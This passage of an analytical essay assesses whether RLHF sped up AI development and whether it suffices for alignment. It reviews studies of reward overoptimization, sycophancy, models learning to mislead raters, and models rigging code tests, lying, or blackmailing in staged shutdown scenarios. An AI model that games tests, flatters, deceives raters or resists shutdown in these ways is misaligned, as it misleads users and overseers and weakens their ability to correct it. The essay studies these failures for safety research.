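Ngo is right that the 2017 to 2020 papers contain little scalable oversight, but research on it has continued. In 2026 Anthropic had a team working on it, led by Sam Marks. Ngo expects this research to improve the training of current models but not to make it possible to supervise much more capable ones.

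He also infers insincerity from the order of events at the companies. People at DeepMind had argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning, and alignment researchers then added reinforcement learning to language models. The inference is weak because Christiano and Irving had meant to combine the two from the start. Ngo also doesn't remember who first made the safety argument at DeepMind, so he can't show that the same people abandoned it.

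*What just happened?* cites InstructGPT and Bing as evidence that RLHF mattered for ChatGPT, but both examples are weaker than Ngo suggests. He misdescribes how OpenAI trained the GPT-3 model that lost to the small InstructGPT, and he states as fact that Bing's chatbot had no RLHF. When a commenter asked about Barnes's objection that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on the preferences of the people who judged it, Ngo conceded that accounting for this could plausibly greatly reduce the hundredfold difference in size.

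He then turned to a more convincing complaint, about candor. Christiano had helped write the InstructGPT paper but did not discuss its results in his essay, and the original version didn't mention ChatGPT. Christiano should have addressed InstructGPT's win over a supervised model of the same size before writing that imitation works nearly as well. But that result shows a clear advantage for RLHF, not the enormous effect Ngo describes.

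### Can acceleration be a benefit?

If speeding up AI made it safer, alignment researchers could accept responsibility for the speedup and count it in their favor. Christiano made a similar argument about overhang, the unused potential for progress, such as idle computing power, that developers could suddenly exploit. He argued that without RLHF people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up in a rush. He also preferred a world where training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because developers who already spend a lot have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

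Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this argument to defend accelerating nearly every input to AI, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each time, they assumed that some other input, usually the supply of chips, would hold progress back. But the AI boom has drawn money into the chip supply too. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39 percent of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

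One commenter on *What just happened?* replied that the overhang argument is about how fast AI progresses at a given level of capability, not when it reaches that level. If AI becomes nearly dangerous while chips are still scarce, it may stay at that level longer, giving governments and researchers more time when their work is most useful. The reasoning is sound, but an earlier boom also leads to more chips, as the commenter acknowledged. If chip production catches up before AI becomes dangerous, the boom will have come earlier without slowing progress later. Marks, who disagrees with Ngo about much else, also thought the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

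### Replies from alignment researchers

Marks told Ngo he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself. He thought studying RLHF before debate was simply good science. Debate also trains models on human judgments, so researchers would need an ordinary RLHF model for comparison to tell whether a good result came from the debating or only from the judgments.

He also thought that alignment progress would almost inevitably make AI more profitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He therefore wanted Ngo to weigh RLHF's benefits as well as show that it sped up AI. He argued that the AI systems of 2026 could do a great deal of damage but mostly didn't. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of that to luck.

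Marks's view of the nature of this work was close to the skeptics'. He said that companies can often move staff with no particular interest in safety onto alignment work that improves their products. This makes such work easier to replace now, but he was describing companies that already know it is valuable, which companies in 2017 did not.

A commenter who had helped test safety benchmarks offered evidence for Ngo's view. Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, including those that measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, which RLHF trains it to do. A better score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that alignment has improved separately from capability.

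The comment that most changed Ngo's mind came from a reader of *What just happened?*, who pointed out that Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of training on human approval, had praised OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization. Yudkowsky liked that the team had anticipated what would happen if it optimized too hard against the reward model and had measured when the summaries got worse. Ngo was surprised, and said this moved him somewhat toward seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looked bad only in hindsight. The experiment also weakens his comparison with a capabilities team, which would want to know when to stop training but would have less reason to push a model well past that point and publish the results.

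Not everyone at OpenAI had accepted the arguments Ngo criticizes. A researcher who had worked on its reinforcement learning team remembered telling colleagues at the time that the safety case for WebGPT, the company's web-browsing model, was obviously wrong.

### How credit and blame depend on the delay

Another commenter said it was "a kind of accounting fraud" to count only the good effects of one's work as counterfactual. For RLHF, this means using one estimate of the delay for both credit and blame. Suppose that safety researchers brought the method forward by *T* months. If each month gave alignment research a benefit *b*, brought advanced AI closer by *s* months, and each month of lost preparation did harm *h*, then

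net effect = *bT* − *hsT* = *T*(*b* − *hs*)

A longer delay makes both the credit and the blame larger, but it doesn't change which is greater.

Invented numbers can illustrate this for delays of one month and two years. Suppose that only 50 people work on safety in the early years, all of them able to use RLHF as soon as it exists, and that 500 do in the last years before advanced AI arrives. Suppose also that each month of progress on RLHF brings advanced AI three days closer.

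| | One month | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Research done with RLHF that would otherwise have been done without it | 4 person-years | 100 person-years |
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives | 3 days | 10 weeks |
| Safety work lost, if the time comes out of the early years | 0.4 person-years | 10 person-years |
| Safety work lost, if the time comes out of the last years | 4 person-years | 100 person-years |

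The longer delay makes both the credit and the blame 24 times as large. On these numbers, anyone who claims two years of credit for RLHF must also accept ten weeks of blame, rather than the three days that go with one month of credit.

Whether RLHF was good on balance depends on which period it shortened. Christiano argued that starting the boom a week earlier removes a week like those of 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risk. On that assumption, the researchers gain much more than they lose. If the time instead comes out of the last years, the loss exceeds the gain. Researchers lose 100 person-years at the end, and the 100 person-years gained by the 50 early researchers are only partly a gain, because those researchers would have done something useful without RLHF. Christiano's error about the size of model that debate needed reduces the gain further, because researchers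 couldn't use much of their head start.

Defenders of RLHF have one legitimate way to claim more credit than blame. Without RLHF, a usable chatbot would probably have come before an equivalent of RLHF, and the investment boom needed only the chatbot. Defenders can therefore claim credit for bringing the method forward by two years and accept blame for bringing the boom forward by only a few months, but they can't also claim that RLHF made chatbots possible.

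People rarely notice work that somebody chose not to do, so public credit doesn't follow this arithmetic. Jan Kulveit described an early 2023 meeting where his research group in Prague discussed how to make language models more capable, for example by giving them space to reason before answering. The group published nothing about these ideas and worked on theory instead. He said it got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, while a group that had pursued the ideas might have become larger and more famous.

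### Who is consistent?

Habryka accused Christiano and others of changing their story. He recalled them saying before ChatGPT that RLHF might well not happen without them, and that it couldn't be a commercial bottleneck because companies would have been working on it if it were. He admitted that he might have misremembered the details. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undone, only that it was valuable to do it sooner.

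Christiano's position in 2023 was consistent, giving alignment research modest credit and very little blame. But it doesn't support people who credit alignment research with ChatGPT and then cite his estimate of a few days when asked what harm the research has done.

*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* describes a view, apparently common among alignment researchers, that aligning models on tasks people can evaluate isn't very hard and that companies would do it anyway to get useful work out of their models. Researchers who believe this should take little credit or blame for RLHF. They agree with the skeptics about RLHF, but not necessarily about systems whose work people can't evaluate.

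Habryka took the opposite view, and he was also consistent. He thought that RLHF mattered a great deal and that nobody else was close to building it, so he credited its developers with a lot of influence and blamed them for how they used it. His argument is weakest on the size of the effect, because much of the $10 billion may have been money that would have gone into AI a few months later anyway.

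Ngo's position is harder to make consistent. If a capabilities team would have produced the same papers, the safety researchers were replaceable, and he can't blame them for much acceleration. He avoids this problem by specifying a "prescient" team, since no such team seems to have existed. But he also rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could have come only from OpenAI, because computing was getting cheaper for everyone. Still, he calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. His claim that alignment researchers drove capabilities forward depends on the work otherwise coming much later, but his complaint about trust doesn't, since people can deceive themselves about small effects.

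One commenter on *What just happened?* estimated that the whole AI safety community had brought advanced AI forward by 24 to 48 months at most. This estimate covers all of the community's influence on AI development, so RLHF could account for only part of the speedup.

### What the skeptics gain

If RLHF was ordinary engineering, done by the people the skeptics considered unnecessary, then skeptics such as Decker are right that practical fixes were the useful kind of work.

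Whether the skeptics were also right about the alignment researchers depends on how soon product teams would have developed RLHF without them. If product teams were a month away, alignment researchers added little, and normal development would have been enough. The skeptics could then call the field unnecessary in this case, but they couldn't also blame it for accelerating AI. If product teams were two years away, normal development was not providing the method when it was first useful, and following Ng's 2015 advice not to work on the problem yet would have delayed it by two years.

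A long delay is especially awkward for skeptics who want AI to advance quickly. Habryka counted 8 to 16 weeks of acceleration as harm, but these skeptics would count it as a benefit and would have alignment researchers to thank for part of it. Ngo goes further in his comments, writing that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can produce orders of magnitude more capabilities progress than equally smart mainstream researchers. He gives no measurements, and Christiano's guess about his own influence suggests a far smaller effect. But even a modest version of Ngo's claim contradicts the idea that people who worry about future AI can't contribute to current systems.

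The skeptics' best remaining argument is that these people were good engineers whose worries had nothing to do with their success. That would be true if they would have worked on human feedback anyway. Schulman might have, but Christiano probably wouldn't have, because he took up RLHF to make his plans for supervising more capable systems possible.

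## Whether RLHF solved the problem alignment researchers worried about, 2022 to 2026

Christiano's defense of RLHF depends on whether training AI on human judgments can lead to safe advanced systems. By 2023, chatbots trained this way usually did what people asked and refused many harmful requests. Some researchers concluded from this that alignment was much easier than the field had expected. Others replied that this was not yet the real test, because people could still check most of what the models did.

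### The case that alignment is proving easy

MIRI used to describe two difficulties. The first was specifying what people value precisely enough for a machine to optimize it, and the second was making the machine pursue that specification. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated the first difficulty with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because the instruction left out everything else Mickey cared about.

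Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 generally does what people intend, even when their literal words say something else. It also gives reasonable answers to moral questions, and he thinks its judgment of which outcomes are good is approaching that of an average person. Developers could therefore ask such a model how good an outcome is, and use its answers as the specification that MIRI thought would be so hard to write.

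MIRI's researchers answered that they had never doubted AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett agrees that GPT-4 may not care about them. But he quotes Soares writing in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task", and Rob Bensinger of MIRI admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language this well so early. Barnett is right that MIRI overestimated one of the two difficulties, that of extracting human preferences. But much of the credit belongs to training on text, which is how a base model learns what people value.

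Quintin Pope, another optimist, argued in 2023 against Yudkowsky's comparison of AI training with evolution. Evolution selected people for having children, yet they invented contraception. Pope replied that evolution could adjust only the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, while AI training adjusts the learned behavior directly, so developers can avoid a bad habit by not rewarding it. He conceded that this isn't easy when the reward comes from a learned model and nobody knows exactly which behavior it rewards, as in RLHF.

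Alex Turner, who had spent years proving theorems about why AI might seek power, came to think that much of the case for alarm was confused. Some researchers argue that training will probably produce a model that schemes, behaving well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, because far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to be sincerely helpful. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) quotes Pope and Nora Belrose's reply that, by the same reasoning, a neural network could never learn addition, since far more functions fit the sums it trained on and get other sums wrong than get them all right. Networks do learn addition, so counting the possibilities doesn't predict what training will find. Turner adds that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had called reinforcement learning unpromising, although reinforcement learning later supplied "humanity's current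 best tools for aligning AI systems".

Turner says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy. His claim covers text prediction followed by "light RLHF" and excludes systems trained to act on their own. When a commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* asked about training a powerful model for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. This exception became more important in 2025, when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became central to training, so his argument applies better to GPT-4 than to the models of 2026.

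Garriga-Alonso made the most confident statement at the end of 2025, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. He thinks that models learn to tell good from bad during pretraining, that a little further training pushes them toward the good, and that existing tools "will probably suffice". Part of his evidence is a simulation in which a model acting as a stock trader, under pressure from its managers, traded on inside information. When the instructions strongly discouraged this, the rate fell to nearly 0 percent, and when they strongly encouraged it, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. He concludes that the model had been guessing what its managers wanted. In another study, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 percent.

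He also answers the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to rebel. He argues that models too weak to take over are also too weak to keep such a plan out of their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen one there. He expects each well-behaved model to help people supervise the next. Others have also become more hopeful. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer.

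The trading example is less reassuring than Garriga-Alonso suggests. The model obeyed a clear prohibition, but somebody had to foresee the offense and prohibit it. His argument about hidden plans is stronger, as long as models reason in readable text and this text reflects what they go on to do.

### Work that people can't check

When raters can judge a model's work, the best way to get a high rating is usually to do the work well, but a convincing imitation earns the same rating if they can't tell the difference.

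This limits what good conduct can prove. Suppose that a model either does what people want or does whatever they will approve of. After watching it behave well, an observer should update the odds between these possibilities as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(good conduct | does what people want) / P(good conduct | does what people approve of)

If both kinds of model behave well on 99 percent of the tasks that people can check, the fraction equals 1 for those tasks, and observing more of them doesn't change the odds. Only tasks on which the two kinds would act differently provide evidence, and raters make mistakes on most of those.

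In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defended RLHF, Christiano also urged readers to reject "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress.'" He wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure. His examples included getting correct answers where overseers can't easily judge the results, fixing cases where a model seems to know something it isn't telling people, and addressing failures so rare that they might never appear in the training data. A chatbot can become much more pleasant to use without progress on any of these.

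He didn't think the method was doomed either. Most of the arguments against it apply only to systems beyond human level, and he saw no way to tell how far beyond. He thought existing arguments made it plausible that such systems would deceive their trainers, but he couldn't justify being 90 percent confident of this rather than 50.

A harsher reply on LessWrong, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, calls the view that RLHF has shown alignment to be tractable "completely wrong", because people can't give good enough feedback fast enough and because RLHF covers up misalignment. That goes too far, since RLHF did show that a model can learn from a practical number of human judgments, though it left open what happens when those judgments are wrong.

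Leike (2026) writes in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers now read a model's outputs to find out what went wrong and whether a fix worked. Once they no longer understand the outputs, he writes, they would be improving a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and considers it unsolved.

### Optimizing against a learned judge

Barnett's proposal to use a model's judgment as the specification raises the practical question of how hard a developer can optimize against a learned judge before the judge fails. OpenAI's summarization team saw this failure in 2020, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it more carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

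Asking people would have cost too much, so Gao and his co-authors used a reward model from InstructGPT with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the language model's true score changed.

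The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the language model's KL divergence from its starting point, the true score R followed these curves:

choosing the best of *n* answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how much the early optimization helps, and β how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh that benefit. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5. The KL divergence for choosing the best of *n* answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this distance corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400. A developer who picked from more than that would get worse answers with higher reward-model scores. The researchers chose this formula using data from up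 to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

Random error can't easily explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both with an average of zero and a bell-shaped distribution. Then

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise vary equally, half of every gain in score is real, so true quality never falls. Since it did fall, the errors must have followed some other pattern, such as a systematic mistake that optimization can exploit.

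Reward models did better when they were larger or had more training data, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance. The KL penalty was less useful than one would expect of a standard part of RLHF. It acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. A language model five times larger exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. This is mildly encouraging for more capable systems, but both models were small.

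Methods without a reward model have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell in the same way with methods such as DPO, and the formula for reinforcement learning fit those results well. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem. Developers can't easily solve it by collecting more feedback, either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect.

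In practice developers can stop early, or collect new comparisons when quality drops. Both remedies require someone who can tell that quality has dropped.

### Flattery

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, is the best-known fault that people attribute to RLHF. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, then asked again about the same text after adding the user's opinion of it. The assistants consistently adjusted their feedback to match that opinion. The study also found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer.

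On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and some soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy.

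*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human preferences are to blame for all this, using three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Its three tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it takes the user's side on a matter of opinion, and how often it validates people who ask for advice.

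After supervised fine-tuning, the three models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Two of the three models abandoned correct answers less often after it. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent during a later stage of training that used verifiable rewards.

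These results weaken the claim that RLHF causes sycophancy, but they don't rule it out. The three models were trained on preferences with DPO and a related method, not RLHF itself. Developers also often take example answers from existing chatbots, so supervised fine-tuning may pass on habits that other models acquired from RLHF. For the question of sufficiency, the cause of sycophancy matters less than whether it remains after training. Training on human comparisons was supposed to teach models what people really want, but all three models were still highly sycophantic afterward.

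### Answers that only look right

A more serious failure would be a model that learned to fool its raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this in training that was not designed to produce it. One task was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program.

The researchers tested the models on 250 questions for each task, before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the rate at which people approved their work by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup. People accepted 41 percent of the wrong answers about stories before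 RLHF, and 65 percent after RLHF with a reward model made for the task. The share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose by 18 points.

The models had learned to make up evidence and attribute it to the story, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better than chance on these models, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

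Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine learning conference. During training, the model received only about the first tenth of a typical story. By GPT-4o's estimate, in 86 to 88 percent of cases this left out the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it had no way to check the answers, and training could reward only persuasiveness. In their own run of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

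They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, the model learned very little. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people, so their result doesn't fully refute the original. The programming tasks had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the task descriptions cut short.

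The original study's first author told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier work had lacked it too. The paper doesn't mention this. Because the reward model lacked the story, the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about a judge who lacks the facts, which is the situation alignment researchers expect with very capable systems. But the model being trained was also missing most of the facts, while a more capable system might have them. This may also explain why the detector failed, since a model that doesn't have the right answer has no hidden knowledge to detect.

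The rerun provides limited evidence in RLHF's favor. When the reward model was given the story, answering correctly was the best way to score well. The three critics still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they point out that optimizing for users' ratings has already done this in real products.

### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Developers began using much more reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025, and new failures followed. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often rigged the tests that were supposed to check its code, and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Most models of that period would resort to blackmail in staged scenarios where people were about to shut them down. Early in 2025, he was worried enough to write an internal Anthropic memo about it.

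He says the memo didn't age well. Anthropic added example answers, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for its reward models. The rate of what the company calls agentic misalignment, which includes the blackmail, fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and stayed there. Results also improved on Anthropic's broader measure, in which one AI system puts the model in a tempting situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and another judges what it does. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Anthropic's best model.

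A model may behave better in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made the model much more likely to recognize tests. The final model was less aware of tests and behaved better. Leike concludes that test awareness explains little of the progress, though he is speaking only about Anthropic's models.

These repairs relied on example answers and synthetic data as well as reinforcement learning, so they were not strictly RLHF, and their success doesn't show that human comparisons alone were enough.

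By August 2026, AI agents could do some of the repair work themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce one failure in a small open model. There were ten failures in all, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

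share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across several benchmarks. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero. This rewards methods that reduce a failure no matter which benchmark measures it. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

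For all ten failures, the agents' best method also worked on a benchmark they hadn't seen and on larger models. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Their best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures those researchers addressed. That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

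Leike hopes to extend this into a system that does alignment research as well as people do and that people can trust to work out how to align much more capable systems. A commenter on his post warned that closely related models would make the same mistakes, so nobody would be checking the research independently. Another reason for caution is that Leike's team at Anthropic, by his account, spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

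Other researchers expect the hardest test to come later, according to Transformer. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods cope with it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but much would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. Amodei has written that problems seem especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they can then do much more, including hide their actions.

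The safety record so far does not prove that methods like RLHF work. It comes from a period when people could still read and understand what models produced, and models too weak to do much harm would have left a similar record.

### Who found the problems and who fixed them

If safety comes with normal development, as Pinker and LeCun argued before RLHF, product teams should have found and fixed most of these failures.

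| Failure or repair | Who did the work | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring overoptimization | Gao and colleagues at OpenAI | Mixed, since Schulman worked on both safety and ChatGPT |
| Sycophancy in five assistants | *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, mostly by Anthropic staff | Alignment |
| GPT-4o's flattery | ChatGPT's users noticed it and OpenAI withdrew the update | Product |
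| Tracing sycophancy through training | Yang and colleagues at Yale and Duke | University |
| Answers that mislead raters | Wen and colleagues at universities and Anthropic | Alignment |
| Errors in that experiment | The ICLR post, begun at Russell's center at Berkeley | Alignment |
| Blackmail in staged scenarios | Leike credits Jon Kutasov with most of the repair | Alignment |
| Automated repairs | Chen and colleagues, in a research program at Anthropic | Alignment |

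This list overstates the alignment teams' share, because those teams publish their results and product teams often fix a fault without telling anyone. For example, programmers would have complained about a model that rigs its tests whether or not Anthropic had an alignment team.

The GPT-4o episode is the clearest case of normal development fixing a fault, and it partly supports the skeptics. The fault was obvious, users complained, and OpenAI acted within days. But the product team had caused the fault by optimizing for what users liked, and alignment researchers had published a way to test for it 18 months earlier. Running such a test before release would have taken little effort.

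Anthropic's repairs look like the patching that Decker expects, since they consisted largely of better examples, prompts and reward data. But finding the problem took more than patching, because someone had to imagine a model facing shutdown and build the scenario before any customer had reason to report blackmail. In the automated study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Anthropic's program paid human researchers, so fixing a well-defined failure may soon need few specialists. People still had to choose the ten failures and decide which benchmarks would count as evidence of a repair.

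Product teams have the least reason to look for failures that customers can't see. Users may notice a flattering answer and complain, but if they accept a subtly wrong analysis, they have nothing to report and may even give it a thumbs-up.
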